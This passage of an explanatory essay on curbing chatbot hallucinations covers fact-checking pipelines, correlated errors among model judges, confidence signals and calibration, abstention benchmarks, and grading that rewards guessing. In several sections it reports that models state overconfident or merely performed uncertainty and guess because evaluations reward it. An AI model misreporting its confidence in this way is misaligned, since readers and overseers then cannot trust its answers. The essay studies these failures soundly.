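*FactCorrector* compared correction from memory with correction using evidence found by search, on drafts that mostly came from other writers. On popular explanations from Reddit, correcting from memory worked nearly as well, raising the share of supported claims by an average of 17 points, compared with 21 for FactCorrector, possibly because the models had seen similar material in training. Biographies were harder, and one model, gpt-oss-120b, made them less accurate from memory but more accurate with evidence. In another test, three models were given 100 claims that were already true. Corrections from memory preserved the meaning of only 17% to 30% of the claims, depending on the model, while FactCorrector preserved 60% to 87%.

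### How good the checker must be

Checkers make mistakes even when they have evidence. To measure how often, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates annotate about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim. The automatic judge built for their benchmark, HalluHard, matched the human consensus on 87.9% of claims, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%.

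SAFE reads only search-engine snippets, whereas the newer judge can open full web pages and PDFs. In one case, SAFE rejected a true claim about rare particle decays because the snippets didn't mention the decays. Some disagreements were about how strictly to judge a claim rather than about the facts. One annotator wanted the claim's exact terminology in the source, while the other accepted a clear paraphrase.

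To see what such figures mean for a reader, suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 30 are false, and the checker is right 88% of the time on true and false claims alike. If the system deletes everything the checker flags, it removes 26.4 false claims and 8.4 true ones. That leaves 3.6 false claims among 65.2, or about 5.5%. In general, if a share *q* of the claims is false and the checker's accuracy is *a*, the false share after deletion is

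*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*]

The table applies this to the same draft, treating the agreement rates as if they were accuracy.

| Checker's accuracy | False claims removed | True claims removed | False share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% (SAFE) | 24.5 | 12.7 | 8.7% |
| 88% (HalluHard judge, rounded) | 26.4 | 8.4 | 5.5% |
| 92.5% (one human against another) | 27.8 | 5.3 | 3.4% |

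All three checkers make the draft much more accurate, but if a better writer makes only 5 false claims in 100, the 88% checker removes 4.4 of them along with 11.4 true claims. Less than 1% of the remaining claims are false, but nearly three-quarters of the deleted claims were true. A better writer therefore needs a more accurate checker. This probably explains why RAC needed its verification step on good drafts, and why most of the rival correctors that *FactCorrector* tested made already accurate answers to history questions slightly worse.

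### A pipeline audited by hand

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested a checker on drafts of this higher quality. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions without retrieval. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from four European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote answers that contained refuted claims, up to three times. Four search settings, each run three times, produced 1,920 final answers.

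The researchers then examined all 606 claims that the checker had refuted in its first pass, and a clinician confirmed the errors. Only 284 of the claims (47%) were hallucinations. The checker had misjudged another 235, which agreed with the guidelines. The rest were correct according to another source or followed a different version of a guideline.

Correction still helped. In the final answers, 49 of the claims that the checker still refuted were genuine errors, and they appeared in 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. The paper describes a roughly tenfold reduction, but it compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counted in claims, the reduction was about sixfold, from 284 to 49. Correction introduced 17 of the 49 errors. When the checker refutes a correct claim, a rewriting model that follows the checker may replace the claim with a false one.

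The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the checker accepted, so it makes a useful pipeline look considerably more reliable than it is. The clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers used this review to estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 errors, or one for every four answers. The errors the clinician found were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

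A single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%.

### When checker and writer share blind spots

The arithmetic above assumes the checker is equally accurate on every false claim. Suppose instead 10 of the 30 false claims rest on misconceptions that the writer and checker share, so the checker passes all 10. It still catches 88% of the other 20. That leaves 12.4 false claims among the 74 that remain, or about 17%, three times the earlier figure. If the checker shared all 30 misconceptions, it would delete only true claims, and the false share would rise from 30% to 33%.

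Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

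Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper estimates the effective number of independent judges as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

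Defenders of post hoc correction can answer that none of these judges looked facts up. If the catalogue entry is in the checker's context, the title of Kalai's dissertation is there too, so a gap in knowledge shared with the model that wrote the answer matters much less. This is the strongest reason to insist on outside evidence, though models can still misread that evidence in the same way. When Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages as the first checker, it repeated 113 of that checker's 235 mistaken refutations.

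Disagreement between checkers is still useful. The clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims, of which GPT-5.4 had disputed 11. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. The numbers are small, but they suggest that human reviewers should start with the claims that two checkers disagree on.

### Cost, lost content and errors already built upon

Checking takes time, and a user who needs a checked answer can't read it as the model writes it. RAC made answers take about four times as long. FactCorrector compares every claim with every retrieved passage, so an answer with 20 claims and 50 passages would need 1,000 calls to a language model. Defenders reply that checking can use a cheaper model than writing, and that human checking costs far more. The cardiology pipeline cost less than two cents per answer in each run, whereas Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around ten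 hours for ten answers. Developers can also reserve the full procedure for legal or medical questions, where an error can have serious consequences.

Lost content is a more serious objection. Human reviewers of 30 FactCorrector corrections found that it fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The drafts averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the average correction fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 true statements. In the cardiology study, the rewriting model sometimes kept a sound claim but weakened it until the checker no longer flagged it. Defenders can reply that a system could attach warnings to doubtful claims and leave the wording alone, which makes sense when a false alarm is more likely than an error.

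Claim-by-claim correction can also miss later text that depends on an error. If a draft dates Kalai's dissertation to 2002 and then argues that it drew on a paper from that year, correcting the date does not remove the argument. One remedy is to split the whole text into claims and check them again after each revision, as the cardiology pipeline does. EVER's original design instead corrects each sentence before the model writes the next. In Li and Flanigan's measurements, this design took 150 times as long as writing without correction, while the version in the table above, which waits until the whole draft is written, took 98 times as long.

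The same problem arises in conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of its context. Fan and colleagues found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer, depending on the model, reappeared in later answers. Correcting each answer before it enters the conversation would stop the model from copying those mistakes, but it could still make them again without copying.

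## Uncertainty signals: warning the reader or declining to answer

Retrieval and post hoc correction both leave some errors. In the cardiology study, roughly one undetected error remained for every four answers, even after several rounds of correction. Uncertainty signals are meant to show the reader where the remaining errors are likely to be, on the grounds that a flagged error does much less harm than a hidden one.

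People accept warnings of uncertainty from human experts. A doctor who says "this is probably viral, but come back if the fever lasts" has given useful advice even if the infection turns out to be bacterial, because the patient knows what to watch for. A chatbot's wrong answer does most of its harm when someone acts on it, and a reader who knows the answer is doubtful can check it first.

Suppose checking a date takes ten minutes and relying on a wrong one wastes two hours. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10/120, or about 8%. A good uncertainty signal lets the reader check only the dates whose chance of error is above 8% and still catch most of the errors, instead of having to check every date or none.

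A model also needs less knowledge to signal doubt than to answer. If the title of Kalai's dissertation isn't in its weights, the model can produce it only by luck, but its probabilities may still show that it was nearly guessing. And a warning doesn't change the text, so it can't replace a true statement with a false one, as some of the correction systems did.

### Four ways to measure doubt

Token probabilities are the uncertainty signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used them on multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could read off the probability the model gave it. Nearly all the probability was usually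 on one option when a model was right, but was often spread across several when it was wrong. The method works only if the developer can see the probabilities, so the researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini models in 2024.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in longer answers, because a token's probability reflects uncertainty about both the fact and the wording. A model that is certain Kalai finished in 2001 might begin with "2001", "In 2001" or "The year was 2001". Its first-token probabilities would be spread over all three, making it look unsure of the year.

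Comparing whole answers avoids this problem. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes the standard method, semantic entropy. The system runs the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then checks which answers mean the same thing, usually by testing whether each one implies the other. The system groups equivalent answers and applies the entropy formula introduced earlier, with *p* now standing for each group's share of the answers.

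Suppose a chatbot gives the title of Kalai's dissertation ten times. Six answers are versions of the "Boosting" title, three are versions of a title about algebraic methods, and one is the correct title. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*H* = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings have a semantic entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten have the same meaning, the value is 0 even if they are all wrong, so semantic entropy, like ordinary entropy, misses errors that the model repeats every time.

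The grouping can also go wrong. If the second model mistakenly splits the six "Boosting" answers into two groups of three, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31, although the chatbot is no less certain. Li and Du point out that the usual procedure sorts answers one at a time, so the result can depend on their order. Their own method lets an answer belong partly to several groups. With both methods, ten answers require about ten times as much computation as one, and Bentegeac and colleagues considered repeated questioning impractical in a clinic.

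A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, even one whose probabilities are hidden. But the model generates a number such as "95" in the same way as any other token, and nothing ensures that it matches the probabilities behind the answer.

It isn't always clear what a model's reported confidence refers to, either. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, told models to report a confidence of 0 if they had given no real answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of abstentions came with a 0. When two of the Claude models abstained without reporting 0, they mostly gave values such as 95% or 98%, which probably referred to confidence that abstaining was right.

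The remaining method looks inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the activations from one layer, and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. They then fit a small classifier, often of the form

*p*(correct) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are fitted numbers, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once trained, a probe costs almost nothing to run and needs only one answer. If a model represents whether it recognises a name, as Claude does, a probe might pick that up even when the answer is fluent and confident. The drawbacks are that probes require access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled answers, and Li and Du warn that they may not work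 well on subjects unlike those in their training data.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. But it would have no discrimination. Its right and wrong answers get the same confidence score, so the score can't help a reader decide which answers to check.

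The opposite can also happen. Suppose another model is also right 60% of the time but reports 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. Its calibration is very poor, because its average confidence of 98.6% is almost 39 points too high. But its discrimination is perfect, since anyone who knew the pattern could remove all the wrong answers by rejecting those marked 98%.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.5, which is chance, and the model that reports 99% or 98% scores 1.

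A common measure of calibration sorts answers into bands by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total number of answers. A developer can often repair poor calibration afterwards. A few hundred graded answers would easily show that this model's "98%" really means 0%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because no relabelling can separate answers that received the same number. When a source calls a model's confidence unreliable, it therefore matters whether the problem is calibration or discrimination.

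### Stated confidence in practice

Bentegeac and colleagues gave 2,522 exam questions to nine models from 2024 or earlier and asked each for an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100. All nine models gave scores above 80, whether their answers were right or wrong, and the scores were nearly always multiples of five. GPT-3.5 typically gave a score of 100 but answered 60% of the questions correctly.

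The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of token probabilities ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 and was higher in all nine models. So the models' token probabilities contained useful information about their errors, but the confidence they stated to the user reflected little of it. Both signals worked better in more accurate models. On exam questions from mainland China, however, the AUROC of token probabilities fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for a small Llama model.

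Some newer models do better. In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude 5 Sonnet, on 3,000 questions at or beyond the limit of what they could know. A quarter of the questions concerned invented people, places or works, a quarter concerned events after the model's training data ended, and a quarter concerned very obscure facts. The rest supplied a document with the crucial value blacked out. The researchers asked for confidence in a separate turn and measured calibration only on unhedged answers.

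Claude 5 Sonnet had the smallest calibration error, at 14 points, compared with 52 for Claude 3 Haiku. But some new models were still poorly calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini's error was 37 points, only slightly below GPT-4o's 42, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the largest error, at 74.

These errors look larger than they would on everyday questions, because an unhedged answer about an invented person can't be right and any confidence in it counts as error. The researchers also excluded answers produced with extended reasoning, which many people now use by default. The results show how models behave when their answers should be uncertain. The differences between models are too large to attribute to the choice of questions, since every model received the same ones.

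The study found no reliable link between how often a model abstained or hedged and how well calibrated its stated confidence was. The share of responses that abstained or hedged ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemma 4 31B abstained or hedged on 57% of questions but was severely overconfident when it answered plainly. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% and had the second-best calibration.

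Even the tendency to hold back varied by task. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of the 14 models on invented subjects but eleventh on documents with a missing value, while Nova Pro, an Amazon model, ranked tenth and first respectively. A developer who tests whether a chatbot admits ignorance about invented subjects therefore can't assume that it will also admit when a contract it was given lacks a date.

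### Declining to answer below a threshold

The simplest use of a signal is to set a threshold, *t*, and show the answer only if the confidence is at least *t*. Otherwise the system abstains, searches or passes the question to a person. The table shows what this can achieve by applying the best threshold for each signal to 100 questions, using the rates that Bentegeac and colleagues report for GPT-4o in the medical study.

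| Policy | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Withheld | Accuracy of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 89.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 89% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 58.7 | 2.9 | 38.4 | 95% |
| Threshold on token probability | 70.3 | 1.4 | 28.3 | 98% |

With the better signal, the system shows fewer wrong answers and withholds fewer right ones. But it still withholds about 19 right answers to stop fewer than 10 wrong ones, which can be hard to justify.

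A system can avoid that problem by flagging doubtful answers instead of hiding them. With the threshold on token probability, the reader would see all 100 answers, 28 of them with a warning. About a third of those 28 would be wrong. A reader who checked only the flagged answers would find 87% of the errors, which is about the strongest argument for uncertainty signals in the evidence.

The figures slightly overstate how well the thresholds work, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they scored. The best threshold on GPT-4o's token probability rounded to 100%, so a developer who picked 90%, which sounds reasonable, would have let through more errors. Thresholds need tuning on graded examples, preferably questions like those the system will face.

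### Filtering claims with a guarantee

A threshold that works well on past questions is not guaranteed to work on the next one. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, provides a limited guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted it to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their system splits an answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes those below a cut-off chosen to provide this guarantee.

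Suppose a developer has 99 old answers in which people have marked every claim true or false. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims. If the highest-scoring false claim in an answer scored 0.62, the cut-off is just above 0.62. An answer with no false claims needs no cut-off.

The developer then sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest. To allow a failure rate α of 10%, the rule takes the one in position

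*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where *n* is the number of old answers and the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 90th cut-off is 0.7. If a new answer about Kalai scores 0.95 for the university, 0.6 for the year and 0.4 for the title, the system keeps the university and deletes the rest.

The promise follows from an argument about ranks. The new answer also has a lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old cut-offs. There is at least a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90, in which case 0.7 is high enough and every claim the system keeps is true. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

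The 90% is an average over questions, and the failures may not be spread evenly. If nine-tenths of users ask about famous people and always get error-free answers, the system could fail every user who asks about an obscure person and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking about new subjects. What counts as "true" depends on the judgments of the people who marked the old answers, including their mistakes.

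The guarantee also doesn't ensure that anything useful will survive the filtering. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. The argument about ranks doesn't depend on the confidence scores being informative, so it would hold even if the system assigned them at random, though the system would then have to delete nearly everything. Conformal filtering provides a dependable error rate, but it doesn't improve the scores' ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

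### How often current models abstain

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models decline to answer without any outside threshold. Its questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. The current version has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and tells it that abstaining is better than being wrong.

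Jackson and colleagues use another model to sort the responses into four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty about the value counts as an abstention.

With *i* for incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for abstentions, the hallucination rate is

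*i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)

Because the formula leaves out fully correct answers, a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrong on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is still a lot for a model instructed to answer only when confident.

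Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version launched in October 2026, shows the lowest rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 54 for Carbon and 46 for Fable 5.1. The other figures in the table are calculated from these and are approximate.

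| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Most professional uses seem to meet that condition, although a person brainstorming might prefer Fable 5.1. On accuracy alone, newer models have since moved ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

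The best abstention rates have improved quickly. Soon after GPT-5.5 came out, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured was Grok 4.20's 17%. The later figure of 4% comes from a newer version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy. The two rates therefore aren't strictly comparable, but removing easy questions is unlikely to make a model look more cautious.

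Some models have low hallucination rates because they answer very few questions. On the earlier version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, eventually had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't hold much expert knowledge, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Even so, a model that answers few questions correctly can be useful as part of a larger system if it tends to abstain rather than guess. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the original questions right, with a hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like this suit systems with search tools, because an "I don't know" can trigger a search. The user then waits a few more seconds instead of going without an answer.

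### Whether readers respond to warnings

Warnings help only if people heed them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. The engine expressed doubt to some participants in the first person, as in the paper's title, and to others impersonally, with phrases such as "It's not clear, but...".

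When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so whether a warning works may depend on its wording.

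*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. With the explanations models write by default, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

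The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, a property called faithful uncertainty. People's confidence moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for the approach. As in the medical exam study, the model had useful information about its likely errors that its ordinary prose didn't convey.

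Participants in an experiment read each answer with some care because their task is to judge it. Someone who sees a hundred hedged answers a week may stop noticing the hedges, particularly if most of them mean nothing. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 150 essays by people with 75 written by models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi distinguishes hedges tied to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to anything. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers had no such instruction, but it does show how easily a request for honesty can produce performed hesitancy.

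The usual objection to uncertainty signals is that users want answers, and a chatbot that keeps expressing doubt is tiresome to read and seems less competent. The 2024 experiment supports part of this objection, since first-person doubt lowered people's confidence in the system. A company therefore has reason to worry if a rival's chatbot always sounds sure.

Defenders can reply that some of that lost confidence was undeserved, and that people made better decisions without it. They can also say that the hedges users have reason to dislike are mostly the ones that appear everywhere. Attaching "I may be wrong" to all 100 of GPT-4o's exam answers doesn't help the reader find the errors, but attaching it to the right 28 would flag nearly all of them and leave 72 answers without a warning. A hedge can also cover only part of an answer. "Kalai took the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but I'm not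 sure of the title" lets the reader rely on the university and look up the title.

I think this reply mostly succeeds, but only for models whose confidence reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52. Warnings based on it would have appeared almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones, annoying readers while protecting them from very little.

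## The criticism that these remedies leave the model's own behaviour unchanged

A search engine, a fact-checker or a confidence threshold can stop a chatbot from giving a false title for Kalai's dissertation, but the chatbot will still tend to invent one when the remedy fails. Several groups of researchers think this leaves the main problem unsolved, though they disagree about what the problem is. Some blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Others think models should monitor their own uncertainty, or that systems should block unsupported answers before anyone sees them. Still others think models misinterpret the text they process.

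### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues found that most tests of language models use right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chatbot responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

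Developers who train and select models for their scores on these benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes a similar point with an essay question about the cotton gin. A pupil who knew nothing about it could write that Thomas Edison invented it in 1910, and cite a historian called John Smith. Pupils rarely do this, because the likely embarrassment outweighs the tiny chance of a mark. Language models have no such deterrent, and over a long training process even wild guesses sometimes earn a reward.

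That account slightly understates how much pretraining penalises overconfidence. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But even a calibrated model must write something when a user asks for a birthday it hasn't learned, and, as Yona and colleagues point out, the internet text it was trained on rarely expresses doubt.

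Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above zero. Multiplying that score by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. The table shows the expected score at different levels of confidence.

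| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Lose 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Lose 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Lose 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With no penalty, a random guess at Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for abstaining. At *t* = 0.75, with a penalty of 3, the same guess has an expected score of about −2.99.

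Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it and one model can be the best at every threshold. They also want the penalties in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. They argue that a separate hallucination test does little good if most of the tests developers care about still reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is a separate test of this kind. Its index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

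Grading explains why models guess instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also explain why a pretrained model's guesses are often wrong, even if everything in its training text is true. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise. They prove that

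error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* compares the model's own output with the training text: it is the difference between the shares of each that have a probability above 1/*E*. It measures miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday in its training text might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model labels every date an error, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the cut-off, so *δ* is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as random guessing among 365 dates.

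This result weighs against blaming the model's behaviour alone, because better incentives could teach the model to say that it doesn't know the birthday but couldn't teach it the date. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call retrieval and self-verification effective mitigations, and in OpenAI's summary of the work, they say that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. They object that these remedies have to work against guessing, which most benchmarks reward. The 2025 paper proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under such grading, but it doesn't measure how far hallucination would fall if the benchmarks changed.

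### Storage and control

Yona and colleagues direct their criticism at tools, which they say solve a storage problem but create a control problem. A model with a search engine no longer has to store every fact, but something has to decide when to search, when to stop and which results to trust. To answer the question about Kalai's dissertation, an agent must first notice that it doesn't know the title. If one page dates the dissertation to 2001 and another to 2002, the agent must decide which to believe, or tell the user that they disagree.

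Developers usually leave some decisions about when to search to a harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its searches and returns the results. A harness can follow rules such as "search whenever the question names a person". But without a usable signal of the model's uncertainty, it can't identify which people the model can already answer questions about correctly, so it will run some unnecessary searches and miss some necessary ones. Tests that grade only the final answer can hide this, because a good search engine can lead to the right answer even when the model gave no sign that it needed to search. Yona and colleagues suggest marking agents down for searching for facts they could already recall, or for accepting a source that contradicts something they recall reliably, even if the final answer is right.

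They call the missing ability metacognition, which means assessing one's own uncertainty and acting on it. In conversation, acting on uncertainty means expressing it. Their goal is faithful uncertainty, in which the wording of an answer is as confident as the model is in that answer. They define the model's confidence by how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. Suppose a chatbot dates Kalai's dissertation to 2001 in six attempts out of ten and to other years in the rest. A faithful answer would be "probably 2001, but I'm not sure". If it said 2002 all ten times, a flat "2002" would be faithful, even though it is wrong.

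This standard may sound low because it only requires a model to report its own confidence, but Yona and colleagues think models can meet it for the same reason. A model would have to compare "2001" with the outside world to know whether it is true, but its own weights and computations already determine the information it needs to report that it is 60% confident in that answer. They conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones, but they see no such barrier to reporting confidence.

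Faithful uncertainty would let a model give doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding them, but it is hard to achieve. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that current models usually sound sure even when their repeated answers conflict. They also warn that training could teach a model to imitate doubt by hedging on cues such as a rare name in the question, regardless of its internal state. Some researchers reject their pessimism about truth and argue that models already represent whether a statement is true, and that better probes will eventually extract this information. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact.

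In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) similarly object that researchers judge models mainly by task performance and treat uncertainty monitoring and self-correction as "auxiliary or post-hoc additions". In their scheme, a system monitors its own activity, evaluates what it finds, changes course accordingly and retains what it learned for later use, so a confidence score that nobody uses is only a diagnostic.

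But unlike many critics of downstream remedies, Ji and colleagues allow self-regulation to take place either inside the model or across a network of tools, users and organisations. A chatbot that detects its own uncertainty, runs a search and passes the result to a separate checker could then count as self-regulating, even though the search tool and the checker are outside the model. If the whole system is the right unit to judge, it matters less that the model would behave as before without its tools.

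### Blocking an answer before the user sees it

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, places the failure at the point where a system releases an answer. A model needs to write sometimes from evidence in its context and sometimes from learned patterns alone. On this account, a hallucination occurs when the system releases text based only on learned patterns as if it were based on evidence. Most remedies check the text after the model has written it. Hintsanen accepts that a later correction may reduce the harm from one answer, but argues that it doesn't fix the failure that allowed the answer's release.

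The proposed solution is a gate that can withhold an answer. It combines three scores between 0 and 1: *A*, the agreement among three answers to the same question; *P*, the similarity of the answers when the question is rephrased; and *C*, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The "support deficit" is

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and the system abstains if *S* is above 0.55.

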